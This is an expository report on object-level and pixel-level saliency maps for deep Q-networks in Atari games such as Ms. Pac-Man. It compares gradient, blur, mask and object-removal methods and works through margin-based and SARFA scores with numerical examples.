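# Object-level and pixel-level saliency for deep Q-networks, and whether objects drive the choice of action

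## What a deep Q-network sees and what a saliency map shows

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that plays a video game from the picture on the screen. It takes in the last few frames and outputs a number for each available move, and the program makes the move with the highest number. DQNs play many games well, but even the first version had several hundred thousand weights, and we can't tell from reading them why Ms. Pac-Man turned left at a junction.

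A saliency map is one attempt to explain a network's choice of action. It is an image the size of the frame, in which brightness marks how strongly each part of the frame affects the network's output. Researchers first made these maps for image classifiers, which name what is in a photograph, and later for game-playing agents. Most of the maps score pixels, but in 2017 a group at Carnegie Mellon University proposed scoring whole objects, such as a ghost or a pellet. The group also argued that objects matter most to the network's decisions and that people find object maps easier to read.

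Saliency maps for deep Q-networks are part of explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain an agent's whole policy (its rule for acting in any situation), a stretch of play, or a single action in a single situation. A saliency map for one frame falls in the last group.

### From the screen to an action

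Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r, which in a video game is the change in score. Its goal is a high return, the sum of all later rewards, with a reward k steps ahead weighted by γ^k. The discount factor γ is usually just below 1, so distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

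Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced the DQN in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) and trained it on seven Atari 2600 games. The console produces a colour picture of 210 × 160 pixels. A preprocessing step turns each frame grey, shrinks it and crops it to 84 × 84 pixels. The program then stacks the last four frames, because a single frame cannot show which way a ghost or a ball is moving. The state s is therefore a block of 84 × 84 × 4 numbers, or 28,224. This block is the network's only input, so the network receives no list of objects, plan of the maze or rules of the game.

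The first two layers are convolutional. Each slides small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. A rectifier (ReLU) after each of these layers sets negative responses to zero. The next layer has 256 units that combine responses from across the screen, and the output layer has one unit per action. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which are eight directions and no input. The better-known 2015 version, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes, has three convolutional layers and played 49 games.

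Each output is a Q-value. Q(s, a) is the network's estimate of the return if the agent takes action a in state s and plays as well as it can from then on. A single pass through the network yields the Q-values of all the actions, and the agent takes

a = argmax over a′ of Q(s, a′),

that is, the action whose Q-value is highest. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that at a junction the outputs are 12.4 for left, 12.1 for up and less for everything else. The agent goes left. Much of that 12.4 may be a forecast of pellets it will eat whichever way it turns, and the choice hangs on the gap of 0.3.

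Training aims to make the network's Q-value estimates consistent over time, without labels for the correct move. Each weight update reduces the squared difference between Q(s, a) and its target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. The agent also makes occasional random moves to explore.

The rewards used in training limit what any map of Q-values can show. Mnih and colleagues clipped every positive reward to 1, so a network trained that way receives the same reward for a pellet as for a bonus fruit worth many times as much. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that their Ms. Pac-Man agent received a reward of zero when a ghost caught it. With such rewards, a ghost can lower the estimated Q-value only indirectly, through the pellets that Ms. Pac-Man can no longer eat once she is caught.

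### The gradient as a map of pixels

Pixel saliency in its basic form comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, who wanted to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on a classifier's score for a class such as "dog". Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put the Q-value of the chosen action in place of the class score. The Q-value is a complicated function of its inputs, but close to one particular input s₀ a linear approximation holds, the first-order Taylor expansion:

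Q(s, a) ≈ w·s + b, with w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s = s₀.

Here s is the input written as one long list, b is a constant, and w is a list of the same length with one slope for each input pixel. If pixel i is brightened by a small amount ε, the Q-value changes by about w_i·ε. Backpropagation, which also computes the slopes used in training, computes all of w in one backward pass.

Simonyan and colleagues' saliency map plots the absolute value of each slope, |w_i|. For colour photographs, they kept the largest value among the three colour channels at each position. A DQN takes four frames as input, so each screen position has four slopes, but the map can show only one value there. Keeping the largest would work here too.

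A bright spot on such a map marks a pixel where a small change in brightness would move the Q-value a lot. People often say the map shows where the agent "looks", but every pixel enters every calculation, so the agent isn't looking in the ordinary sense.

A pixel with a large gradient did not necessarily contribute a lot to the output. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) show this in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* with a linear model. If f(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is w for every image, so a crowded maze and a blank screen produce identical maps. The nonlinearity of a deep network reduces this problem but does not remove it. Fong and Vedaldi give the problem as one reason why gradient maps are so diffuse, with strong responses in parts of a photograph that contain nothing of interest.

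Li and colleagues show a gradient map for a Ms. Pac-Man frame in which the agent goes right. The agent is a double DQN, a variant whose training rule curbs inflated Q-values. They complain that the map highlights only a "vague region" and doesn't make clear which objects are involved or why the agent prefers right to the alternatives.

### Other ways to draw the map

In the ordinary gradient, a rectifier blocks the returning signal wherever its unit was off during the forward pass. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced *guided backpropagation*, which also blocks the signal wherever it is negative on the way back. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) compares the two rules. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) reports that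 guided backpropagation makes maps of photographs slightly sharper, with fewer high-scoring pixels. On a Ms. Pac-Man frame, it should show scattered specks and edges with less haze between them. However, the map is no longer the gradient of the Q-value, and it tends to leave out evidence against an action, such as a ghost that lowers the Q-value of going left.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju et al., 2016) uses the gradient only as far back as the last convolutional layer, which outputs a small grid of values for each filter. The method averages the gradient over each grid to get a weight for that filter, adds the grids up with those weights, and sets negative totals to zero. The resulting map can be no finer than the grids. In the 2013 DQN, each grid has 9 × 9 cells, so one cell is more than nine pixels wide when the map is enlarged to the size of the frame. A Ms. Pac-Man map therefore consists of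 blurry patches that can each cover a ghost, some pellets and a piece of wall.

In a Carnegie Mellon master's thesis, *Transparency in Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, Sundar (2018) doubts that the method suits game agents at all, because the frames in which a network moves "up" look little alike, whereas images labelled "dog" share visible features such as a dog's face.

*Blur perturbation* leaves the gradient aside and changes the picture. Greydanus and colleagues blur a small patch of the current frame, run the network again and record how far the output moves. The altered frame is

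I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M,

where I is the frame, A is a blurred copy of it, M is a soft-edged spot around the chosen point (a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 pixels), and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The score of the point is half the squared distance between the outputs before and after. They repeat this at every fifth pixel in both directions, about 256 patches on their 80 × 80 frames, and enlarge the resulting grid into a map of soft spots. Squaring the difference discards its sign, so the map cannot show whether a region counted for or against.

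The method blurs part of the frame instead of covering it with a flat grey patch, which would add edges and colours that were not in the frame. A blurred ball in Pong is still there, but its position is less certain.

Greydanus and colleagues studied agents trained with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) rather than DQNs. An A3C network outputs a probability for each action and one value estimate for the state, and theirs also carried a memory from frame to frame. In Ms. Pac-Man, the saliency maps of several partly trained agents highlighted the corridors of the maze but not the ghosts or Pac-Man. Greydanus and colleagues suggest that these agents used the corridors to track Pac-Man's position, since eating the dots changes how a corridor looks. The agents played badly, so the finding is more useful for diagnosing failure than for describing skilled play.

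*Optimised masks* hand the choice of region to a search procedure. In Fong and Vedaldi's method a mask m gives each pixel a number between 1 (keep) and 0 (delete), where deleting means blurring heavily, adding noise or filling with a flat colour. Gradient descent then looks for the mask that minimises

λ₁ · (amount deleted) + λ₂ · (roughness of the mask) + (output for the masked image).

The output in the original method was a class probability, which Sundar replaces with Q(s, a). The method finds a small, smooth region whose removal greatly lowers the output. On a Ms. Pac-Man frame, this region is one or more rounded blobs, which may cover only part of a ghost or join it to the pellets beside it.

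The roughness term is needed because an unconstrained search finds masks that fool the network. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's photographs, the mask drew sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky and left the pole it should have deleted. They also randomly shift the image by a few pixels during the search so that the mask cannot rely on an exact alignment. A successor method, in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), fixes the mask's area in advance, so it does not have to balance size against effect.

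When the output is a Q-value, the deletion search looks only for parts of the image whose removal lowers that value. It therefore misses a ghost whose removal would raise the Q-value.

Sundar ran the gradient, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and the optimised mask on the same Ms. Pac-Man frame with the same trained DQN, and reports that they lead to "vastly different interpretations" of why the network acts as it does. The methods can disagree without three of them being wrong, because a network can respond quite differently to the tiny changes described by a gradient than to the large deletions made by a mask.

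The comparison omits blur perturbation. The thesis wrongly describes the work of Greydanus and colleagues as ordinary gradient saliency on blurred images, when in fact they devised the blur method because they found gradient maps poor. The omission is unfortunate because the method is closely related to object saliency. Both remove something from the frame and measure the effect.

### Object saliency and its two claims

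Object saliency removes one detected object from the frame and scores that object by the resulting change in the chosen action's Q-value.

Object saliency maps first appeared in a 2017 conference paper by Li and colleagues. They also proposed a way to train better agents by giving the network extra input layers that mark where each type of object is. Because reward clipping makes objects of different worth hard to tell apart, they instead scaled rewards by the largest one in the game. They argued for object maps on the grounds that people think in objects, and their evidence was a handful of Ms. Pac-Man frames shown alongside the maps.

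Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, repeated the description of the method nearly word for word and added a pilot experiment with 40 participants. They also criticized pixel maps more strongly, calling them "not intelligible to people" where the first paper had called them "not obvious for people to understand".

Sundar's thesis, supervised by Katia Sycara, a co-author of both papers, collects this work and adds new tests. It also makes both claims. The first is that "objects in an input frame are most important for affecting a neural network's decision". The second is that "salient regions identified by object saliency are human interpretable". The conclusion goes further, claiming that people understand object maps better than the existing alternatives.

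The first claim is about the network, and could be settled without human participants by changing things in the frame and recording the outputs. The second is about people, and settling it requires giving them a task to do. Neither claim supports the other. A program that drew a bright ring around the nearest ghost in every frame would produce maps that anyone could read, but they would carry no information about the network. The gradient is an exact fact about the network, but hardly anyone can read it.

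The first claim is also imprecise. "Most important" implies a comparison, presumably with the background, and "decision" could mean the Q-value or the choice of move. An object map cannot compare objects with the background, because it scores only detected objects. If a DQN relied on the look of empty corridors, as those A3C agents seem to have done, its object map would still show only ghosts, pellets and Pac-Man.

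## How objects are found, masked and scored

A program removes an object from a frame by painting over the object's mask, which is the set of pixels that belong to it. It removes one object at a time and restores the frame before removing the next.

A separate detector produces the masks, and a researcher chooses the rule for painting over the objects. Both affect the saliency map, although neither is part of the network. The Carnegie Mellon group detected objects by template matching in the two papers and by graph segmentation in Sundar's thesis.

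### Matching hand-made templates

Li and colleagues made small pictures of each game's objects by hand, to serve as templates. Their program slides each template across the frame and calculates at every position how well it fits the patch underneath. They tried three measures of fit from OpenCV, a free computer-vision library, and settled on the normalised correlation coefficient. Its standard form is

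R = Σ T′·I′ / √(Σ T′² · Σ I′²),

where T′ is the template minus its own mean brightness, I′ is the patch minus its mean, and the sums run over the template's pixels. A perfect fit gives 1, an unrelated patch gives about 0, and a negative image gives −1.

For example, a template might have four pixels with brightness 0, 0, 8, 8, and a patch might have 10, 10, 50, 50. Subtracting each one's mean gives −4, −4, 4, 4 and −20, −20, 20, 20, so R = 320/320 = 1. The measure ignores overall brightness and contrast, which helps when an object changes shade but causes errors when shade distinguishes one kind of object from another. On a grey image, a ghost that Ms. Pac-Man can safely eat would match the template of a dangerous ghost with the same shape.

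To test the detector, Li and colleagues picked 100 random frames from each of five games and labelled the objects by hand. Precision is the share of reported objects that are in the frame. Recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector reports, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Game | Object types | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 2 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
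| Riverraid | 4 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Space Invaders | 3 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Bank Heist | 3 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The detector never reported an object that was absent, but it missed between 4% and 12% of the labelled ones. A strict matching threshold would produce this pattern. Li and colleagues chose these games because their objects are easy to tell apart, so the detector would probably do worse on other games.

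If the detector misses an object, that object stays blank on the saliency map and looks the same as an object with no effect. The totals also don't show which objects were missed. In a Ms. Pac-Man frame with 100 pellets and four ghosts, a detector that found every pellet and no ghosts would have a recall of 0.96.

### Dividing the frame into regions

Template matching requires someone to draw every object in advance. Sundar replaced it with the method in *Efficient Graph-Based Image Segmentation* (Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher, 2004), which divides any image into regions of similar colour.

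The method links each pixel to its eight neighbours and gives each link a weight w, the absolute difference in brightness between the two pixels. At the start, every pixel is a region of its own. The program goes through the links from the smallest weight to the largest. When a link connects two different regions A and B, the program merges them if

w ≤ min( Int(A) + k/|A| , Int(B) + k/|B| ).

Here |A| is the number of pixels in A, and Int(A) is the largest weight among the links used to build A (zero for a single pixel). Two regions merge when the step in brightness between them is small compared with the variation inside each one. The term k/|A| is an allowance that shrinks as the region grows. A larger k favours larger regions, but Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher point out that k is not a minimum size.

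Many regions of an Atari screen are a single flat colour. For two flat regions, Int is zero, and the rule reduces to w ≤ k divided by the size of the larger region. Sundar sets k to 300. The program handles zero-weight links first, so both regions are complete before it reaches a link between them. For a dot of 4 pixels on a background of 5,000, the limit is 300/5,000 = 0.06, so the two merge only if their brightness differs by 0.06 or less. Brightness runs in whole steps from 0 to 255, so any visible dot remains a separate region.

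In a clean-up step, Sundar then merges every region smaller than 5 pixels into a neighbour, so the dot becomes part of the background. AOMedia, an industry group for open video formats, hosts a copy of the method's C++ program, which goes through the links a second time and joins the regions on either side of a link if either is below the minimum size.

Because the limit is so low, the resolution at which the program looks for objects matters. The preprocessing for the 2013 DQN shrinks areas to just over a quarter of their original size, so an object that covers 16 pixels on the console's screen covers only about four in the network's input. Sundar describes segmenting colour images, which suggests that the program looks for objects on the full-size screen.

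The thesis's other settings also differ from those meant for photographs. Sundar first smooths the frame with a Gaussian 0.2 pixels wide, which changes almost nothing because a neighbouring pixel gets about four millionths of the central pixel's weight. Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher use 0.8 to remove digitisation artefacts, which an emulator's picture doesn't have. That width gives a neighbour 46% of the central weight, enough to blur a 4-pixel dot badly. Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher set k to 150 for pictures of 128 × 128 pixels and to 300 for pictures of 320 × 240 or more, and an Atari screen falls between these sizes. The notes with AOMedia's copy of the code give 20 pixels as a typical minimum segment size, and the examples on Felzenszwalb's web page for the code, *Graph Based Image Segmentation*, use 50 and 100. Minimums like these would remove small bullets and pellets.

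The method finds regions of one colour, and an object can contain several such regions. Suppose a ghost has a body of 60 pixels and an eye of 6. The allowance is 300/60 = 5, so the eye stays separate unless its brightness is within 5 of the body's. Sundar requires the merge condition to hold in all three colour channels, which makes a merger even less likely. The eye is also too big for the clean-up to absorb, so the program would mask the eye and the body as two objects.

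Segmentation also turns the floor of the maze, the walls and the score into regions. Sundar shows a segmented Space Invaders frame next to the main objects extracted from it, but gives no rule for choosing them. Segmentation does not name the regions, whereas template matching identifies the type of object. The thesis later generates sentences about "pellets" and "cherries", so the names must come from another step.

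### Filling the hole

Li et al. and Iyer et al. fill each mask with the background colour. Sundar describes using Telea's inpainting method in the thesis section on masking, but filling the mask with the background colour in the section on the score. Sundar doesn't specify which procedure produced the maps.

Telea's method fills the hole from its edge inwards. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of the known pixels around it. Known pixels get more weight if they are close to the missing one, lie near the perpendicular to the hole's edge, or lie on the same contour. The fast marching method sets the order, so that the missing pixels nearest to the known part of the image are filled first.

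The two fills give the same result against a plain black corridor, because an average of black pixels is black. They differ when the surroundings are more complicated. If a ghost's mask touches a wall, inpainting can smear some of the wall's colour into the corridor. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, the chicken may be standing on a lane marking. Filling its mask with the road colour then leaves a gap in the line, while inpainting may continue the line across the masked area.

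A third option is to blur the object, as Greydanus and colleagues do with patches of the frame. A wide blur makes a pellet almost invisible but leaves a pale smudge where a large ghost was, so the score may understate the effect of removing the ghost. A blur can also mix in pixel values from a neighbouring object.

The exact shape of the mask also affects the score. If the mask is one pixel too small, a thin outline of the ghost remains. If the program fills the whole rectangle of a template match, it may delete a pellet beside the ghost and add the pellet's effect to the ghost's score.

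### When the filled frame is unfamiliar

A DQN is trained on frames from the game, but masking can produce one that would never occur in play, such as a maze in mid-game with no Pac-Man. Training does little to make the Q-values for such a frame sensible, so they may change because the object is gone or because the frame is unlike those used in training.

Let s be the original frame, s_fill the painted one, and s_game the frame that the game would draw if the object weren't there. Then

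Q(s, a) − Q(s_fill, a) = [Q(s, a) − Q(s_game, a)] + [Q(s_game, a) − Q(s_fill, a)].

An object saliency map shows only the sum of the object's effect (the first bracket) and the effect of the paint used to mask it (the second bracket).

Suppose that the Q-value for going left is 12.4 with a ghost nearby, 12.9 if the game draws the same scene without the ghost, and 11.9 if the ghost is painted over. The ghost lowers the value by 0.5, but the saliency map gives it a score of 12.4 − 11.9 = +0.5, so it appears to support going left. The sign is wrong because painting over the ghost gives a value 1.0 lower than the scene drawn without it.

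How bad the problem is depends on the object. Empty corridors are common in training because Ms. Pac-Man eats the pellets. But she can't leave a full row with one pellet missing from the middle, because she has to eat her way there. Most object maps of Ms. Pac-Man contain many pellets, and the program removes each one singly, leaving the rest of its row in place.

Sundar notes in a discussion of optimised masks that a perturbation has to suit the type of image, but the thesis doesn't compare fills for object masks. Such a comparison would take little compute. If a ghost scores +0.5 with the background colour and −0.4 with inpainting, neither score is reliable. Agreement between the fills would be weaker evidence that the score is right, because they could all share a fault. For example, a maze without Pac-Man looks unusual whichever fill is used.

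### The same object in earlier frames

The network's input contains four frames, and an object in the latest frame usually appears in the previous three too. Li et al. and Iyer et al. detect objects in the latest frame when they build the extra input layers for their object-sensitive agents. Neither the papers nor the thesis specifies which of the four frames the program paints over to make the saliency maps.

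If the program paints over an object in only the latest frame, the object seems to vanish suddenly. This can produce a large score even for an object that the network was not using. For example, a filter might detect motion by subtracting a pixel's brightness in the latest frame from its brightness in the previous one. For a stationary pellet of brightness 100, the result is 100 − 100 = 0. If the program paints the pellet black in only the latest frame, the result is 100 − 0 = 100, a strong signal of movement. If it paints the pellet black in both frames, the result is 0 again.

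Painting over the same pixels in all four frames works for a pellet, which doesn't move. A ghost moves between frames, so a fixed mask leaves parts of it visible. To remove it completely, the program has to recognise the same ghost in each frame and mask it there.

### The score, its sign and its cost

The two papers define the score of an object O as

w(O) = Q(s, a) − Q(s_O, a),

where a is the chosen action and s_O is the input with O painted over. If the Q-value of going left is 12.4 and falls to 11.9 without a certain pellet, the pellet scores +0.5. If it rises to 12.9 without a certain ghost, the ghost scores −0.5. Li and colleagues call an object with a positive score "good" and one with a negative score "bad". This sign is the object's valence, and the basic pixel map has nothing like it.

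In the thesis, Sundar subtracts in the opposite order, Q(s_O, a) − Q(s, a), so the same pellet scores −0.5. On the thesis's maps, objects that support the chosen action are darker than those that don't. Comparing numbers between the papers and the thesis requires reversing the sign of one set. This report uses the papers' sign.

In one of Sundar's Ms. Pac-Man frames, the agent goes left, and the saliency map marks pellets above and to the left as supporting the move. It also marks a row of pellets below and to the right, but that row isn't necessarily a reason to go left, because it may add as much to the value of going right.

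Li and colleagues, and later Iyer and colleagues, count 2k forward passes for k objects, one with each object and one without it. But the original frame is the same every time, so the program needs to compute Q(s, a) only once, and k + 1 passes are enough. For 100 objects, that is 101 passes instead of 200. Blur perturbation, with roughly 256 patches, needs about 257 passes. The basic pixel map needs one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of objects.

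Each pass outputs a Q-value for every action, so the same k + 1 passes also show how each object affects the Q-values of the eight actions that the Ms. Pac-Man agent didn't choose. The object map doesn't include these effects.

### Newer ways to find the objects

An Atari game stores information about its objects in order to draw them, so a program can read that information from the game. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of tools that use two methods to list the objects in each frame with their category, position, width, height and colour.

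The vision method filters the frame by colour and uses its developers' knowledge of where objects can appear. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle and the score digits are the same orange, but the method can tell them apart because the paddle always stays within a certain part of the screen. The method covered 46 games at the time of the paper.

The memory method reads objects' positions from the console's 128 bytes of RAM. It covered 44 games and ran on average 50 times faster than the vision method. To work out what each byte does, Delfosse and colleagues had people, random agents and DQNs play the games while the vision method tracked the objects. They then looked for bytes that correlated with the objects' positions. They also changed bytes and watched how the picture changed. Some positions need further decoding because a game may store an anchor point and an offset separately.

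Delfosse and colleagues compare the memory method with SPACE and SPOC, two neural networks that discover objects in images, on seven games. The average F1 scores are 94% for the memory method, 77% for SPOC and 31% for SPACE. In Ms. Pac-Man, SPOC scores slightly higher than the memory method, at 90.5% against 87.4%, and SPACE scores 0.4%. The memory method's scores measure its agreement with the vision method, where detections match if their centres are within 5 pixels of each other, so they aren't comparable with Li and colleagues' scores, which are based on hand-labelled frames.

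The lower figure in Ms. Pac-Man is partly due to blinking ghosts, which can be missing from one frame and back soon after. The memory method keeps a ghost on its list throughout, while the vision method lists it only when it is visible. With the memory method, the program may therefore mask a ghost that the game hasn't drawn in any of the four frames. It then paints over empty corridor, and the ghost's saliency score is about zero, however dangerous the ghost is. With the vision method, a ghost that isn't listed gets no score.

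Blinking also makes a single frame with a ghost removed a less unusual input, since the network may have been trained on many such frames. But a network that has learned to handle blinking may respond to that frame as if the ghost were still there. The 2015 DQN removes most blinking from its input by taking the larger of each pixel's values in two consecutive frames, so a program that masks the raw screen must mask the ghost in both frames.

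Both methods give an object's rectangle and colour, not its exact outline. A program can make a mask by selecting the pixels of that colour inside the rectangle. This works well for an object of one colour but misses a ghost's eyes, which are a different colour. The memory method helps with the four-frame stack because it follows the same object from frame to frame, whereas the vision method makes a new list of objects for each frame.

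Promptable segmentation models are an option for games whose memory nobody has decoded. A user clicks on an object or draws a box around it, and the model returns its outline. Meta released the best-known example, Segment Anything, in 2023, and its successor, SAM 2, can follow the outlined object through a video. This tracking would solve much of the stack problem if SAM 2 can handle Atari graphics. However, it was trained mainly on photographs and ordinary video, and Delfosse and colleagues warn that objects of only a few pixels are hard for neural networks to detect.

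### Who decides what counts as an object

The person who draws the templates decides what counts as an object in template matching. In segmentation, the settings determine which regions exist, and a person or a further rule picks some of them. OCAtari users rely on its developers' lists, and users of a promptable model choose objects by clicking on them.

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) also define their objects in advance, to add up the pixel saliency within each one. They use only frames that contain all the chosen objects with no overlaps, so it is clear which object each pixel belongs to. But if the chosen objects include both Pac-Man and the ghosts, this rule excludes any frame in which a ghost is touching Pac-Man.

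The lists differ on whether walls count as objects. Li and colleagues include walls among the objects of Ms. Pac-Man, alongside Pac-Man, the pellets and the enemies. Delfosse and colleagues define objects as "small elements (relative to the agent) with which it can interact", and treat the maze as background. They admit that leaving it out can cause trouble for an agent that learns from a list of objects, since the maze determines where the agent can go. Counting walls as objects also causes a problem, because filling a masked wall with the colour of the corridor shows a passage that doesn't exist in the game.

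Score digits are objects in OCAtari, but the user can switch them off along with other display elements such as the number of lives. Delfosse and colleagues reason that an agent should, in principle, be able to ignore them. A saliency map should help show whether a particular network does. In Ms. Pac-Man, the score rises as the pellets disappear, so the digits contain information about how far the game has progressed. A network whose input includes the digits could use that information, and a map that leaves them out would not show that it did.

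Pellet scores depend on whether the program removes pellets together or one at a time. Suppose the agent is about to eat a row of eight, one per step, for a reward of 1 each and nothing afterwards. With γ = 0.99, the row adds 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁷ ≈ 7.7 to an accurate Q-value. Removing the whole row therefore gives it a score of about 7.7, while removing one pellet at a time gives each a score between 0.93 and 1. A nearby ghost with a score of −3 would rank below the row but above any single pellet in absolute value.

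## Mathematical analysis of value and choice

An object's score measures how much the object adds to the Q-value of the chosen action, but not whether the agent would choose a different action without the object.

Suppose Ms. Pac-Man reaches a junction where the Q-values are 10 for left, 9 for right and 8 for up, so she goes left. Removing a nearby pellet lowers all three values by 3. Removing a ghost in the right-hand corridor hardly changes the value for left but greatly raises the value for right.

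| Frame | Left | Right | Up | Action taken | Object score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 9 | 8 | left | |
| Pellet removed | 7 | 6 | 5 | left | 3 |
| Ghost removed | 9.8 | 10.6 | 8 | right | 0.2 |

The pellet's saliency score is fifteen times the ghost's, but removing the pellet does not change Ms. Pac-Man's choice to go left. She goes left only because of the ghost, and would go right if it were removed.

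The sign of the score can also be misleading. Suppose the ghost lowers the value of left by 0.5 and the value of right by 2. Its score is −0.5, so Iyer and colleagues would call it a "bad" object. But Ms. Pac-Man goes left because of the ghost, since without it left would be worth 10.5 and right 11, and she would go right.

### State value and advantage

A Q-value is the sum of two parts,

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a),

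where V(s) is the value of the state and A(s, a) is the advantage of action a. For an agent that always takes the best action, V(s) is the highest Q-value in that state. The chosen action, written â, then has an advantage of zero, and every other action has an advantage of zero or less. At the junction V is 10, and the advantages are 0 for left, −1 for right and −2 for up. V(s) is the same for every action, so the choice depends only on the advantages.

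Since A(s, â) = 0, the object score becomes

w(O) = [V(s) − V(s_O)] − A(s_O, â).

The bracket is the change in the situation's estimated value. The last term is how much lower the original action's value is than the best action's once the object is gone. For the pellet, the sum is 3 − 0 = 3. For the ghost, it is only (10 − 10.6) + 0.8 = 0.2, because two larger effects, −0.6 and 0.8, almost cancel.

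If the agent would choose the same action without the object, the last term is zero and the object score is just the change in the value of the state. This is probably true of most objects in most frames, because removing one pellet out of a hundred seldom changes the action.

### Scores that follow the choice

The action margin is the Q-value of the chosen action minus that of the best alternative:

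m(s) = Q(s, â) − max over b ≠ â of Q(s, b).

An object's effect on the margin is m(s) − m(s_O), with both margins computed for â, the action chosen in the original frame. At the junction the margin is 1 with or without the pellet, so the pellet's effect is zero. Without the ghost the margin is 9.8 − 10.6 = −0.8, so the ghost's effect is 1.8. Removing an object changes the choice when the object's effect is larger than the original margin.

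To see what the object map leaves out, let w_a(O) be the drop in the Q-value of any action a when object O disappears. The agent abandons â if, for some other action b,

w_â(O) − w_b(O) > Q(s, â) − Q(s, b).

The map shows only w_â(O). For the ghost, the left side is 0.2 − (−1.6) = 1.8 and the right side is 10 − 9 = 1. The program needs no extra passes to calculate this.

The change in margin is more informative than whether the choice changed. An object whose removal cuts the margin from 1 to 0.1 strongly influences the choice, even though the agent still goes left. When two actions are nearly tied, almost anything can change the choice, including the color used to fill the mask.

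Another option is to turn the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, with the softmax function:

P(s, a) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ over b of exp(Q(s, b)).

Adding the same amount to every Q-value leaves these shares unchanged, so V(s) does not affect them. The share for the action "left" is 0.67 in the original frame, 0.67 without the pellet and 0.29 without the ghost. The ghost therefore scores about 0.37 and the pellet scores zero.

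Softmax shares depend on the scale of the rewards. If every reward were a tenth as large, the Q-values would be 1, 0.9 and 0.8, and the agent would play as before, but the ghost's score would fall from 0.37 to about 0.02. Dividing the Q-values by a suitable constant would fix this, but someone has to choose the constant. The shares also aren't the probabilities with which a DQN chooses its actions.

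### SARFA

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) built a saliency score on the softmax share, called SARFA ("specific and relevant feature attribution"). They criticise the object score directly, using a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to b6, trapping Black's rook and queen. A white knight matters to this move because it protects the bishop, while the white queen plays no part. But removing the white queen lowers the value of every move White could make, so the object score marks her as important, as it does the pellet at the junction.

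SARFA combines two quantities. Specificity is the drop in the chosen action's softmax share when the program removes a feature:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s_O, â).

Relevance measures whether the removal leaves the other actions in the same proportions. The program leaves out â and calculates softmax shares for the remaining actions, before and after the removal. It compares the two sets with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

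D = Σ over a ≠ â of P_rem(s_O, a) · ln[ P_rem(s_O, a) / P_rem(s, a) ],

where P_rem denotes the shares without â. D is zero if the proportions stay the same and grows as they diverge. Puri and colleagues convert it to K = 1/(1 + D), which runs from 1 down towards 0, and take the harmonic mean of K and Δp:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

The harmonic mean of Δp and K is low if either is low. At the junction, the pellet has Δp = 0, so S = 0. For the ghost, Δp is 0.37. Right's share of the probability of the other two actions rises from 0.73 to 0.93, which gives D = 0.13 and K = 0.88. The ghost's SARFA score is therefore 0.52.

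SARFA ranks the pellet and the ghost correctly, but its relevance term, K, is harder to justify. Puri and colleagues intend it to lower the scores of features that mainly affect other actions, such as a black pawn whose removal makes a different bishop move more attractive. But an obstacle affects the choice by making an alternative worse. Suppose a second ghost stands in the upward corridor, so that moving up is worth only 2. Without that ghost, moving up would be worth 12 and the agent would choose it. Left would then trail by 2, compared with 0.8 when the first ghost is removed. Yet the second ghost's SARFA score is only 0.22, while the first ghost's score in the same frame is 0.59. The second ghost scores lower because raising the value of up from 2 to 12 changes the relative proportions of the actions other than left so much that K falls to 0.13.

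Whether this is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. SARFA highlights features that specifically support the chosen move, which suits a chess player who wants to see how a tactic works. Someone asking why Ms. Pac-Man went left instead of up needs to know about the ghost in the upward corridor, which the change in margin would show.

The SARFA formula also makes sense only for features that raise the chosen action's share, since a negative Δp can give absurd results, so it doesn't show which objects lower that share. Like the object score, it can't show that an empty space mattered, because there is nothing to remove. Puri and colleagues note this about empty squares in chess, and the same is true of an open corridor.

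SARFA was better than the object score at picking out the pieces that chess experts considered important. However, none of the agents was a DQN. The chess tests used Stockfish, which searches ahead through possible moves, and the Atari examples used A3C agents, with blurred patches in place of objects. SARFA assumes access to Q(s, a), which an A3C network doesn't output.

### Objects that work together

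All the scores so far remove one object at a time. Puri and colleagues admit that treating features separately may produce incorrect maps.

Suppose two ghosts stand one behind the other in the right-hand corridor. Going left is always worth 10. Going right is worth 9 if either ghost is there and 14 if both are gone. Removing only one ghost changes nothing, because the other still blocks the way, so both ghosts score zero by every measure above. Removing both would make the agent turn right instead of left.

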